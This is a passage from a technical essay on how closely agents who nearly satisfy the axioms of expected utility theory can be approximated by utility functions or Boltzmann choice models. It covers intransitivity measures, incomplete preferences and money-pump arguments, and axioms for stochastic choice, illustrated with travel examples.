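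A gap this large changes choices substantially. The traveller would choose the surprise draw over a lottery with a 99% chance of Rome and a 1% chance of Oslo. An agent that maximised ℓ would prefer the Rome–Oslo lottery to the surprise draw whenever the chance of Rome was above 50%. Each extra bit of uncertainty makes a lottery slightly better for the traveller, so the small deviations all go in the same direction and can add up to a large gap.

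This happens at a small ε only when there are very many towns. With κ = 0.01, a gap of 1/2 requires 2⁵⁰ towns, or about a million billion. No one chooses among that many holiday destinations, but an outcome can also be a whole sequence of events, and 50 yes-or-no events have 2⁵⁰ possible sequences. For such outcomes, the guarantee weakens by ε for each event.

An experimenter who asks only about lotteries with two or three prizes would see small deviations and could easily miss the problem. One question about a widely spread lottery would reveal it, because the price list used to measure ε can also measure that lottery's value directly.

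### Infinitely many prizes

When there are infinitely many prizes, a small ε does not guarantee a small δ. For any ε > 0, we can choose n large enough that 1/(2 log₂ n) < ε, and give the traveller a taste for variety among only n of the towns. This traveller satisfies ε-reduction but is at least 1/4 away from every expected utility function.

If utility has no upper limit, the gap can be infinite. *Seven views on approximate convexity and the geometry of K-spaces* (Cabello Sánchez, Castillo and Papini, 2005) gives an example using lotteries over infinitely many prizes. The function in the example equals a lottery's entropy if only finitely many prizes are possible, and zero otherwise. It satisfies the Hyers–Ulam condition with ε = 1, but no convex function stays within a finite distance of it. Multiplying the function by a tiny positive κ reduces ε to κ, but the distance remains infinite.

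The guarantee weakens with more prizes because of the geometry of the set of lotteries, not the number of dimensions as such. Cabello Sánchez and colleagues show that on a ball or a cube of any finite dimension, a function that is linear up to ε lies within a fixed multiple of ε of an exactly linear one. The multiples they prove are 224 for a ball and 1,202 for a cube. These are too large to be useful in practice, since the logarithm in the bound for lotteries doesn't reach 224 until there are about 2²²⁴ prizes. But the points of a cube can represent bets that pay between £0 and £1 in each of n possible states of the world, so the guarantee for such bets does not have to get worse as the number of states grows.

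### Bets with unlimited stakes

Chambers and Echenique prove a theorem about bets of this kind with no upper limit on the payments. No one tells the agent how likely the states are. A bet x pays some amount in each state, and u(x) is the sure payment that the agent finds exactly as good as x, so gaps between utilities are now in pounds. The benchmark is subjective expected utility: the agent behaves as if it assigned a probability to each state and valued every bet at its expected payment. (This assumes that the agent is neutral towards ordinary risk. Otherwise the payments can be in units of utility.)

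Averaging two bets means paying the average of their payments in each state. Under exact independence, the averaged bet is worth the average of the two values. The approximate axiom allows an error φ, which may depend on the bets:

|u(½x + ½y) − ½u(x) − ½u(y)| ≤ φ(x, y).

Theorem 3 applies if, for every pair of bets, the sum

φ(x, y) + ½φ(2x, 2y) + ¼φ(4x, 4y) + …

is no greater than some fixed number Θ. Then a subjective expected utility v lies within Θ of u for every bet, provided that preferences are also continuous and the agent prefers a bet that pays more in every state. If the error is never more than ε, the sum is at most 2ε. So if averaging is always accurate to within £1, some set of probabilities predicts the agent's value for every bet to within £2, whether there are two states or two million.

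The bound doesn't depend on the number of states because the proof scales up the stakes instead of combining outcomes. Averaging the bet 2x with a bet that pays nothing gives x, so u(x) is within φ(2x, 0) of half of u(2x). Half of u(2x) is in turn within ½φ(4x, 0) of a quarter of u(4x), and so on. Dividing by ever larger numbers shrinks the errors at high stakes, so u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converges to a limit v(x), which is within Θ of u(x). The averaging errors vanish in the limit, so v is exactly linear. The probability of a state under v is therefore the fraction of the stake that the agent would pay for an enormous bet on that state. This argument doesn't work for lotteries, because probabilities can't exceed 1.

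The condition requires errors to stay below Θ at all stakes, because the first term of the sum is φ(x, y) itself. This is stricter than Chambers and Echenique's description of the requirement, that errors grow more slowly than the stakes, which alone does not give one bound for every bet. For example, if errors grow with the square root of the stakes, the same proof gives a gap that also grows with the square root. The gap then has no upper limit in pounds, though it becomes a negligible share of a large stake.

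### Two models of ambiguity

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility model, an agent considers a range of probabilities and values each bet by the least favourable one. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%. A bet that pays £100 on red is worth £40 to the agent, and so is a bet that pays £100 on black. Averaging the two bets gives £50 whatever the colour, so the average is worth £10 more than either bet, and this difference is the error.

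If we multiply the stakes by ten, the error becomes £100. The error grows in proportion to the stakes, so every term in the sum for Theorem 3 is £10, and the sum is infinite. A sharper theorem couldn't help, because the theorem's conclusion is also false here. When the stakes double, a maxmin agent's values double, and so do the values under any v. Any gap between them therefore doubles too, and eventually exceeds every limit. There is a gap because, in the enormous bets from the proof, the agent values a bet on red and a bet on black at 40% of the stake each, and these values don't add up to 100%.

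The same reasoning applies to every agent whose preferences stay the same when all payments are scaled up by the same factor, a property called homotheticity. If such an agent satisfies the condition of Theorem 3, then u equals v exactly. The taste for variety behaves like maxmin here, because if we replace the probabilities in mH with payments, doubling every payment doubles both the bonus and the averaging error.

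Klibanoff and colleagues' smooth ambiguity model can satisfy the condition. The agent has several hypotheses about the probabilities and a degree of belief in each. It calculates a bet's expected payment z under each hypothesis, applies a function f to each z, and averages the results, weighted by its degrees of belief. A concave f makes the agent ambiguity-averse, a convex f makes it ambiguity-loving, and a linear f gives subjective expected utility.

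Chambers and Echenique analyse two choices of f: the convex function √(1 + z²) and the concave function z − e^(−z). Both approach z as z grows, so the agent becomes neutral towards ambiguity when the expected payments are large under every hypothesis. In both cases, u differs by at most 1 from the expected payment under the average of the hypotheses.

The values of this u are not yet sure payments, since u assigns 1 or −1 to a bet that pays nothing. Converting them to sure payments keeps the gap below 1, because it is then the difference between two numbers between 0 and 1. The gap can be much smaller. For example, if the agent considers a 40% and a 60% chance of red equally likely and uses the concave f, the gap for bets on red peaks at about 0.01, when the stake is about 4.5, and is negligible at a stake of 100. However, the bound is 1 in whatever unit f uses, so if one unit is a million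 pounds, the gap is only guaranteed to be below a million pounds.

Chambers and Echenique chose these functions to show that behaviour at high stakes determines whether a good approximation exists. They don't claim that people are neutral towards ambiguity when stakes are high. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation. With f(z) = √z, the agent in the last example always values a bet on red at about 49.5% of the stake instead of 50%, so the gap grows without limit as the stake rises, as it does under maxmin. But the gap never exceeds about 0.5% of the largest payment, compared with 10% for the maxmin agent. For agents whose values scale with the stakes, a bound on the gap as a share of the stakes is more informative than one in pounds.

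## Preferences that are nearly transitive or nearly complete

Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply to an agent whose preferences are even slightly cyclic or incomplete. Slight intransitivity is fairly harmless, because an agent whose cycles are rare enough or small enough behaves much like an agent with a ranking. The effect of slight incompleteness depends on why the agent fails to rank two options. If they are too similar to tell apart, a single utility function still fits the agent's preferences well. If the agent fails to rank them for another reason, every utility function may fit badly.

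### Counting cycles

Suppose an agent chooses between every two of n options, with no ties. Three options form a cyclic triple if the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If there are no cyclic triples, the agent's choices follow a ranking, so the share of triples that are cyclic is a natural measure of intransitivity. An agent who tosses a coin for every choice makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average, since two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are cyclic. With many options, no agent can make the share much higher than a quarter.

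Fox and Sudakov (2008) prove in *Unavoidable patterns* that if an agent's choices between every pair of n options contain t cyclic triples, reversing at most 27√(nt) choices produces a ranking. Their proof picks an option, say Lyon, that beats at least a sixth of the others, loses to at least a sixth, and belongs to at most 18t/n cyclic triples. Everything the agent prefers to Lyon goes above it, and everything else goes below. If the agent prefers something below Lyon to something above it, that choice must be reversed, but it also forms a cyclic triple with Lyon, so there are at most 18t/n such choices. The proof sorts the upper and lower groups in the same way, and stops when the groups are so small that reversing half the choices inside them adds little to the total. The sorting takes at most 18√(nt) reversals and the leftover groups at most 9√(nt).

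With 1,000 options and one cyclic triple in every 100,000, this comes to about 35,000 reversals, or 7% of all pairs, so some ranking predicts at least 93% of the agent's choices. But for any ranking, either it or its reverse predicts at least half of the choices, so the bound is informative only when fewer than about 0.05% of triples are cyclic.

The constant 27 is probably far too large, and Fox and Sudakov did not try hard to reduce it. The square root cannot be removed, however, as their example shows. An agent ranks ten equal groups of options but has cyclic preferences among three equal clusters within each group. With many options, about 0.22% of triples are cyclic, and turning the agent's preferences into a ranking requires reversing about 2.2% of its choices. With 100 groups instead of ten, cyclic triples become a hundred times rarer, but the necessary reversals become only ten times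 rarer.

The number of cyclic triples can also exaggerate how intransitive an agent is. If an agent ranks 1,000 options consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, that one choice creates 998 cyclic triples. The count also ignores how much the options differ in value, so a reversal between two similar hotels counts as much as one between a holiday and a broken leg.

### Measuring the strength of preferences

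*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. It splits the strengths into a part that comes from a utility function and a purely cyclic part, using a method called Hodge decomposition.

Suppose a traveller would pay £4 to swap Oslo for Paris and £5 to swap Paris for Rome, but only £3 to swap Oslo for Rome. If the strengths of preference were consistent, the last figure would be £9, so the mismatch is £6. The decomposition spreads it equally over the three swaps.

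| Swap | Traveller would pay | Utility part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo for Paris | £4 | £2 | £2 |
| Paris for Rome | £5 | £3 | £2 |
| Rome for Oslo | −£3 | −£5 | £2 |

The utility part assigns 0 to Oslo, 2 to Paris and 5 to Rome. No other utility function has a smaller sum of squared errors. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole (38 + 12 = 50), so by this measure 24% of the traveller's preferences are cyclic. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Counting cyclic triples would not reveal this inconsistency, because the traveller's choices follow the ranking Rome, Paris, Oslo. If the traveller would instead pay £1 to swap Rome for Oslo, the choices would be circular and the cyclic share would rise to 79%.

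The decomposition also yields an approximate theorem in one line. Let X(a, b) be the strength of the agent's preference for a over b, which is negative if the agent prefers b. When the agent has compared all n options with each other, the best-fitting utility s(a) is the average of X(a, c) over every option c, with X(a, a) = 0. Substituting this in gives

X(a, b) − (s(a) − s(b)) = average over c of [X(a, b) + X(b, c) + X(c, a)].

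The bracket is the mismatch in the triple a, b, c. So if ε is the largest mismatch in any triple, the utility reproduces every strength to within ε. The agent can choose against s only when the two options differ by less than ε in utility. Unlike the bounds for lotteries, this bound does not get worse as the number of options grows.

It requires a strength of preference for every pair. Suppose a traveller has compared each of four towns only with its neighbours in a ring, and would pay £1 to move from each town to the next. No three towns have all been compared with one another, so there is no triple to check, yet the preferences are entirely cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call such patterns harmonic, and the decomposition separates them from cycles of three.

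### Choices from a budget

Shoppers choose from everything they can afford, so economists need a measure of consistency that doesn't require pairwise choices. They usually use the critical cost-efficiency index, which Sydney Afriat proposed in 1973. Suppose tea costs £2 and coffee £1 in one week, and the prices swap in the next. A shopper spends £10 each week, on four teas and two coffees in week 1 and on two teas and four coffees in week 2. At either week's prices, the other week's basket costs only £8. The shopper therefore chose each basket when the other was cheaper, and no utility function that increases with both goods can explain that.

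The index measures how much we must shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. For a number c of at most 1, we treat a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost up to c times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest c at which these preferences contain no cycle in which some basket costs strictly less than its limit. In the example, it is 0.8.

Afriat's theorem, which Polisson and Quah (2024) reprove in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, restates this in terms of utility. The condition holds at c if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, that ranks each purchase at least as high as every basket costing up to c times as much. So some utility function explains the shopper's two purchases if we ignore baskets less than 20% cheaper. Polisson and Quah also show that, whichever such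 function we choose, the shopper could have reached the same utility in at least one week while saving almost 20%.

People often describe the 20% as money wasted. Echenique, in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), questions this reading and shows that someone with less stable preferences can have a higher index than someone with more stable ones. Polisson and Quah see no problem with interpreting the index as a shortfall in cost efficiency. I think Echenique's caution is right if the index is meant to grade people.

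A shopper who wanted tea in week 1 and coffee in week 2 scores 0.8, even though they wasted no money in either week, judged by their tastes that week. If one week's budget covers everything the other's does and more, purchases that use up the two budgets can't contradict each other, so even a shopper who spends each full budget at random scores a perfect 1.

### Differences too small to notice

Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, proves that the index equals the inverse of a just-noticeable difference, the factor by which a basket must grow before the shopper is sure to notice the improvement. An index of 0.8 corresponds to a factor of 1.25, so someone with stable tastes who may overlook any improvement smaller than 25% could make the shopper's contradictory purchases.

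The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had built a theory of such preferences in 1956. Someone who likes sweet coffee can't taste one extra grain of sugar, so each cup seems as good as the next in a long series. But the same person clearly prefers the last cup to the first. Indifference is then not transitive, although strict preference is. In Luce's model, which he called a semiorder, there is a utility u and a fixed threshold τ, and the agent prefers a to b exactly when

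u(a) > u(b) + τ.

Dziewulski uses a more general model in which the threshold varies between options. In both models, the agent's choices reflect a complete ranking, which indirect comparisons can reveal. If the agent can't distinguish a from some third option but clearly prefers that third option to b, then a ranks above b.

An agent with this failure still resembles a utility maximiser. From any menu, it picks an option that no other noticeably beats, so its choice is at most τ below the best. The small errors along the series of cups don't build up, because the agent can compare the first and last cups directly. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) extends the idea to lotteries by giving each lottery an interval of utilities instead of a number.

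In Luce's model, if an agent can't rank two options, adding anything worth more than 2τ to one of them makes the agent prefer that option.

### Gaps that a bonus does not close

Other gaps in preferences remain when one option is slightly improved. Someone who can't decide between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may remain just as undecided after the law firm raises its offer by £1,000. Johan Gustafsson discusses this example in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016). On one reading, the person has no preference between the careers, and on the other, it is indeterminate what the person prefers.

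Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that if preferences are incomplete but otherwise satisfy the VNM axioms, a set of utility functions can represent them. The agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in the set. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent doesn't rank the two. The set is essentially unique, in that two sets describe the same preferences only if they generate the same functions through positive weighted sums, added constants and limits.

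An agent can be far from any single utility function even if it leaves very few pairs of options unranked. Suppose someone has settled utilities for 999 careers, spread evenly from 0 to 1, but one function in the set puts a clarinettist's career at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.9. Only about 800 of almost 500,000 pairs are unranked, or 0.16%. The best compromise function puts the clarinet at 0.5 and contradicts none of the person's preferences. Yet the person may stick with the clarinet when offered a career worth 0.89, a loss of 0.39 on that function. Adding more careers with settled utilities would make the share of unranked pairs as small as we like without reducing this loss.

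The size of the disagreement between the functions is therefore a better measure than the number of unranked pairs. If every function in the set is within η of some function v, the agent prefers p to q whenever v(p) exceeds v(q) by more than 2η. The unranked pairs are then no worse than a just-noticeable difference of 2η.

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth interprets a set of utility functions as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. His example is an agent that won't swap mushroom pizza for pepperoni, or pepperoni for mushroom. If the committee decided by majority, three members could produce cyclic preferences, and Jiang and colleagues note that a person who judges by several criteria can face the same problem. A lack of information could also leave the same gaps in an agent's preferences, even if the agent has no subagents.

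### Whether gaps make an agent exploitable

A traveller scores towns for food and for scenery, and prefers one town to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If ten towns have scores of (1, 10), (2, 9) and so on up to (10, 1), the traveller ranks none of the 45 pairs. If the traveller accepts a swap only for a town they prefer, neither score can fall, so no series of swaps can leave them with a worse town than they started with.

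A less cautious traveller, who accepts any swap that isn't for the worse, can lose. Suppose this traveller swaps a trip to Lyon, at (5, 5), for one to Bergen, at (3, 8), and then swaps Bergen for Lyon with a worse hotel, at (4, 4). Bergen is unranked against both Lyon trips, so the traveller accepts each swap and ends up with a worse version of the original trip. This is the basic pattern of a money pump against incomplete preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers such arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

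Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The traveller can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. After giving up Lyon at (5, 5), they refuse it at (4, 4). Gustafsson excludes this policy by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible. The assumption has some appeal, since a traveller holding Bergen faces the same future whether or not they once held Lyon. Thornley thinks it is likely false, and an agent that remembers its past choices can violate it.

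Wentworth and David Lorell object instead to the cautious traveller, who misses possible gains. *Why Not Subagents?* withdraws Wentworth's earlier claim that nothing need be wrong with the agent in the pizza example. Suppose the traveller holds Lyon at (5, 5), and the next offer will be (9, 4) if a coin lands heads or (4, 9) if it lands tails. Both are unranked against Lyon, so the cautious traveller would decline either. But a traveller who commits to accepting whichever comes up expects 6.5 each for food and scenery, so both subagents would vote for that commitment before the toss. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, and that such an agent has reason to make its preferences more complete.

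Sami Petersen's answer is a rule for planning ahead. The agent discards every plan that another available plan beats by its own preferences, chooses any of the rest, and sticks to it. Petersen proves that an agent following his rule does not pursue dominated strategies, even though its preferences remain incomplete. The traveller has four plans:

| Plan | Expected food | Expected scenery |
|---|---|---|
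| Decline both offers | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only on heads | 7 | 4.5 |
| Accept only on tails | 4.5 | 7 |
| Accept either offer | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Only the first plan is worse than another on both scores. The traveller can avoid this dominated plan by choosing any of the other three, without ranking Lyon against the towns on offer.

Each of the three remaining plans nevertheless maximises some weighted average of food and scenery. Accepting only on heads is best if food has more than 80% of the weight, accepting only on tails is best if it has less than 20%, and accepting either offer is best in between. The traveller's preferences don't determine the weight, but a traveller who follows any one of these plans chooses as if there were one.

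The same holds across several trips if the traveller plans them together. Accepting only on heads for one trip and only on tails for the next gives an expected total of 11.5 for both food and scenery, while accepting either offer both times gives 13 for both. An agent that plans its whole life at once must therefore trade off food and scenery at consistent rates, and will look much like an agent maximising a single utility function. An agent that plans each trip separately, or doesn't foresee the later offers, can use a different weight each time.

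## From a nearby utility function to high likelihood under Boltzmann choice

Kwa conjectured that an agent satisfying a weakened version of the VNM axioms has high likelihood under Boltzmann rationality. The conjecture is false as he worded it, because an agent can be as close to the axioms as we like and still make choices that no Boltzmann model of expected utility predicts more than slightly better than coin-flipping. A version of the conjecture holds if the agent rarely has to choose between nearly equal options.

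### From δ to a likelihood

Section 2 bounded δ, the greatest distance between u and ℓ. The step from δ to likelihoods is new here and is not in Chambers and Echenique's paper, but it takes only a few lines.

Suppose the agent always picks the option with the highest u from a menu of n options. Call its choice a, and let b be any other option. As in Section 2, ℓ(a) is at least ℓ(b) − 2δ, because ℓ is within δ of u for both options. Under Boltzmann choice with utility ℓ, the likelihood of a is

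1 / (1 + sum over the other options b of exp(β(ℓ(b) − ℓ(a)))).

None of the n − 1 terms in the sum exceeds exp(2βδ), so

likelihood ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(2βδ)).

This bound is correct but useless. It never exceeds 1/n, the likelihood under random choice, and raising β makes it worse.

The bound is so weak because it has to cover menus in which the options are nearly tied. Suppose instead that the best option under ℓ leads every other option by at least g, where g is greater than 2δ. That option then also has the highest u, so the agent picks it. Each term in the sum is now at most exp(−βg), and

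likelihood ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−βg)).

In the earlier example with three prizes and ε = 0.01, δ was 0.02. Suppose β is 50 and the agent chooses between two options. If it picks the worse option in a near-tie, the likelihood of that choice is at least 0.12. If the options are 0.1 apart, the likelihood of its choice is at least 0.993. Larger menus need a larger β to keep the same guarantee. With 100 options and the same gap, β = 50 guarantees a likelihood of only 0.60, and guaranteeing 0.993 requires a β of about 96.

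### A counterexample with two menus

ℓ is only one expected utility function, and another might fit the near-ties better. The suspense-loving traveller from Section 2, who nearly satisfies the reduction axiom, shows that this doesn't rescue the conjecture. The traveller's bonus for suspense is 0.036 × P(1 − P), where P is the chance of Paris.

The traveller is offered Paris for certain, worth 0.7, or a 70.5% chance of Rome (with Oslo otherwise), worth 0.705, and takes the gamble. If a coin toss decides whether the traveller gets the chosen option or Oslo, choosing Paris is worth 0.359 (0.35 plus a suspense bonus of 0.009) and choosing the Rome gamble is worth 0.3525, so the traveller switches to Paris.

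Independence makes every expected utility function rank the two pairs the same way, so at least one of the traveller's two choices has a likelihood of at most one half, whatever β is. If the traveller faces the two menus equally often, the best expected utility function and the best β give each pair of choices a likelihood of 0.277, compared with 0.25 for coin-flipping.

If we make the suspense bonus a hundred times smaller, the deviation from the axiom shrinks by the same factor. The traveller still reverses if the gamble offers a 70.005% chance of Rome, and the best likelihood is still 0.277. So no ε above zero guarantees a high likelihood on every set of menus.

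Neither choice lowers the traveller's expected utility under ℓ by more than 0.009. But likelihood depends on how predictable the choices are, and a model in which tiny mistakes are random fits poorly when the traveller always makes the same one.

### How near-ties affect the best β

An observer who fits a Boltzmann model chooses the β that makes the whole record most likely. A high β fits the clear choices well but makes every choice against ℓ very unlikely, so the best β depends on how many near-ties the record contains.

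Suppose all menus have two options. In some share of them, the agent picks the option that is worse by 0.04, the most that δ = 0.02 allows. In the rest, the options differ by 0.1 and the agent picks the better one. The table gives the best β for ℓ and the geometric mean of the choices' likelihoods.

| Share of near-ties | Best β | Mean likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 33 | 0.83 |
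| 30% | 20 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 11 | 0.54 |
| 72% | 0 | 0.50 |

In general, the best β is zero once the share of near-ties reaches g/(g + 2δ), which is about 71% here. The table shows the worst case, in which the agent gets every near-tie wrong. If it got half of them right, the best β in the second row would be about 42 and the mean likelihood would be 0.89.

A fitted β depends on the menus as well as the agent, so the same agent can have a β of 56 in one experiment and 11 in another even if its preferences haven't changed.

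### Agents that already choose noisily

So far the agent has maximised u exactly. If it instead makes Boltzmann choices based on u, we can drop the condition on the menus. Replacing u with ℓ then lowers the average log likelihood of a choice by at most

β²δ²/2.

The proof bounds the average loss in log likelihood from replacing u with ℓ, which is the relative entropy between the two sets of choice probabilities. The replacement changes each exponent βu by between −βδ and βδ, a range of 2βδ. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about bounded random quantities, the relative entropy is at most one eighth of the square of this range, or β²δ²/2.

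With β = 10 and δ = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.02, so ℓ predicts the agent's choices almost as well as u does. With β = 50, the loss can be as much as 0.5, which would reduce the typical likelihood of a choice by 39%. A noisier agent is easier to approximate because it chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal utility, so the likelihood falls little if ℓ ranks them wrongly.

This is closer to what Kwa wanted, but it assumes that the agent's choices follow a Boltzmann rule, which we would like to derive from axioms.

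### Axioms for choice probabilities

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Several economists and psychologists have therefore replaced the preference relation with probabilities. Let P(a, b) be the probability that an agent picks a when the alternative is b. We can say that the agent prefers a to b if P(a, b) is above one half.

Luce proposed an axiom for choice probabilities in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states an equivalent condition, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. If a traveller is twice as likely to pick Rome as Paris when those are the only options, the same must hold after we add Oslo. Together with the assumption that no option on the menu has probability zero, this condition is necessary and sufficient for Boltzmann choice with some utility function. But Luce's theorem allows that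 function to assign any value to any lottery, so it need not be an expected utility.

Gérard Debreu's quadruple condition, from 1958, requires that P(a, b), the probability that the agent picks a over b, is at least P(c, d) if and only if P(a, c) is at least P(b, d). This makes sense if the probabilities reflect differences in utility, because u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d) exactly when u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d). Debreu also assumed a form of continuity called solvability. If the agent picks a over b with probability 0.8 and over c with probability 0.6, then for every probability in between there is some option over which it picks a with that probability. He proved that, under these conditions, some utility function exists for which P(a, b) depends only on u(a) − u(b) and increases with it. Economists call this a Fechner model. The curve from utility differences to choice probabilities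 need not be the Boltzmann one, and the utility function need not be linear in the probabilities of prizes.

Blavatskyy (2007), in *Stochastic Utility Theorem*, gets expected utility by adding a version of independence. Under his axiom of common consequence independence, if two lotteries share a component, such as a 50% chance of Oslo, replacing it with the same alternative in both lotteries leaves the choice probability unchanged. He also assumes continuity and strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if the agent picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it picks a over c at least as often as in either of those pairs. Under these axioms, the probability of choosing one lottery over another depends only on the difference in their expected utilities, and never falls as that difference grows. It can stay constant, as in the tremble model, a special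 case in which the agent makes a mistake with the same probability however much is at stake.

*Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) separates common consequence independence into two weaker axioms. Weak independence makes the utility linear in the probabilities. Stochastic symmetry makes the noise depend only on differences in utility. For example, if every gamble gives either Rome or Oslo, it requires that the agent is as likely to pick Rome over a 70% chance of Rome as to pick a 30% chance of Rome over Oslo, because the chance of Rome differs by 30 percentage points in both pairs.

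Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, arrives at exactly the model in Kwa's conjecture by combining Luce's axiom with probabilistic versions of continuity and independence. Ordinary independence is too weak to give this model because it concerns only which of two lotteries the agent usually picks. With it, choice probabilities are proportional to exp(h(V)), where V is an expected utility and h can be any increasing function.

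For example, let h(V) be 10V³. The agent then picks Rome over a 70% chance of Rome 99.9% of the time, but picks a 30% chance of Rome over Oslo only 57% of the time. It usually picks the lottery with the higher expected utility, but it errs more often when both options are poor. Dagsvik's strong independence axiom rules out this pattern. It requires that if the agent picks a over b at least as often as it picks c over d, the same holds after we mix all four lotteries with a fifth in the same proportion. With this axiom, h must be linear, so the agent's choices follow the Boltzmann rule for an expected utility function, with β absorbed into the units of V.

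An agent can satisfy these axioms and still choose very unreliably. A Boltzmann agent with β = 0.001 satisfies all of them exactly, and its more frequent choices also satisfy the VNM axioms exactly, but it picks the better option barely more than half the time. The suspense-loving traveller, by contrast, is perfectly reliable but slightly biased. A single number for how close an agent comes to the VNM axioms would combine unreliability and bias.

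### Relaxing the probabilistic axioms

Blavatskyy, Dagsvik and Ryan state their theorems for agents that satisfy the axioms exactly. We can prove a simple approximate version of Luce's theorem by comparing every option with a fixed reference option o.

Suppose the log odds between two options never differ by more than ε from one menu to another. Fix an option o, and let v(a) be the log odds of choosing a over o from the menu {a, o}. On the menu {a, b, o}, the log odds of a over b equal the log odds of a over o minus the log odds of b over o, which are within ε of v(a) and v(b) respectively. On any other menu containing a and b, the log odds of a over b differ from this by at most ε. So in every menu, the log odds of a over b are within 3ε of v(a) − v(b), and every choice probability is within a factor of exp(3ε) of the Boltzmann probability for v.

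If v also nearly satisfies reduction, so that its value for a mixture is within ε of the weighted average for the parts, the halving argument from Section 3 applies. It gives an expected utility function within ⌈log₂ k⌉ε of v on lotteries over k prizes. Each choice probability is then within a factor of

exp((3 + 2⌈log₂ k⌉)ε)

of its value under Boltzmann choice with that expected utility function. For three prizes and ε = 0.01, this is about 7%.

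The result holds for all menus, including those with near-ties, but the condition is much stricter than it looks because ε measures errors in log odds. For an agent with β = 50, an error of 0.01 in the log odds corresponds to an error of only 0.0002 in normalised utility. A more reliable agent therefore has to come closer to exact reduction.

Approximate versions of Debreu's and Blavatskyy's theorems appear to be unproved. One difficulty is that their conditions mostly concern which of two probabilities is larger, and a small error in a probability can correspond to a large error in utility. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 50, a utility difference of 0.2 between two options gives the better one a probability of 0.99995, and doubling the difference raises that probability by less than 0.0001.

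### Boltzmann choice from the cost of deciding

Another justification for the Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as a sensible response to the effort needed to avoid them. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, assume that carrying out the intended choice takes effort, and subtract the disutility of this effort from the utility of the outcome. They give axioms for a disutility function that produces the Boltzmann rule as a special case. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach a similar trade-off from physics by treating computation as a physical process that uses up resources.

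In the simplest version, the agent starts with default probabilities Q, which describe how it would choose without thinking. It moves to new probabilities P at a cost proportional to the relative entropy D(P‖Q), and maximises

expected utility under P − (1/β) × D(P‖Q).

The solution is to choose each option a with probability

P*(a) = Q(a) × exp(βu(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute P* into the objective, which becomes (ln Z)/β − D(P‖P*)/β. The first term doesn't depend on P, and relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*. If every option has the same default probability, P* is the ordinary Boltzmann rule.

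In the example from Section 1, Paris has utility 0.7 and a coin toss between Rome and Oslo has expected utility 0.5. With β = 10 and equal defaults, always choosing Paris incurs a penalty of 0.069, which leaves 0.631. Choosing Paris 88% of the time gives an expected utility of 0.676 with a penalty of 0.033, which leaves 0.643. The agent therefore does better by making some mistakes. As β grows, the penalty disappears and the agent becomes an exact maximiser.

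*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search procedure that can produce such choices. The agent draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability exp(β(u − u*)), where u* is the highest utility it could get. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, u* = 0.7, so the agent always accepts Paris and accepts the coin toss 13.5% of the time. It ends up choosing Paris in 88% of cases, and the search takes 1.8 draws on average. In the paper's simulation with a million options, search effort grew roughly in proportion to β, and each further increase in effort improved the result by less.

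When the default isn't uniform, someone who habitually books Oslo may still book it often, even if it is their worst prize. An observer who assumed a uniform default would mistake the habit for a taste. At a single noise level, the two can produce exactly the same probabilities. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives axioms that separate them by following how choices change as the noise varies, while the utility and the bias towards each option stay fixed.

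This derivation also depends heavily on the measure of cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) studies agents who incur a cost to acquire information before choosing. If the cost is based on Shannon entropy, their choices take the Boltzmann form. With other costs from a broader class, and a given set of prior beliefs, their choices can follow any additive random utility model, in which the agent adds a random term to each option's utility and picks the highest total. So limited effort explains why an agent makes more mistakes when less is at stake, but it doesn't imply the Boltzmann curve.

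### Bias, similar options and low β

In the Allais choices, the difference in expected utility between C and D is a quarter of the difference between A and B. Under the Boltzmann model, someone with a moderate preference for B will therefore pick B fairly reliably, but choose between C and D almost at random. They will pick B and C together more often than A and D together, so noise alone can make one violation of independence more common than the opposite one. Blavatskyy notes that his axioms allow this pattern, known as the common ratio effect.

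However, noise cannot make someone who prefers D choose C more often than D. If 80% of a population chooses B, then under Boltzmann choice at most 44% can choose C, even if people have different utilities and values of β. Kahneman and Tversky found that 65% did. Most of their respondents shared a bias, which no value of β can explain as noise.
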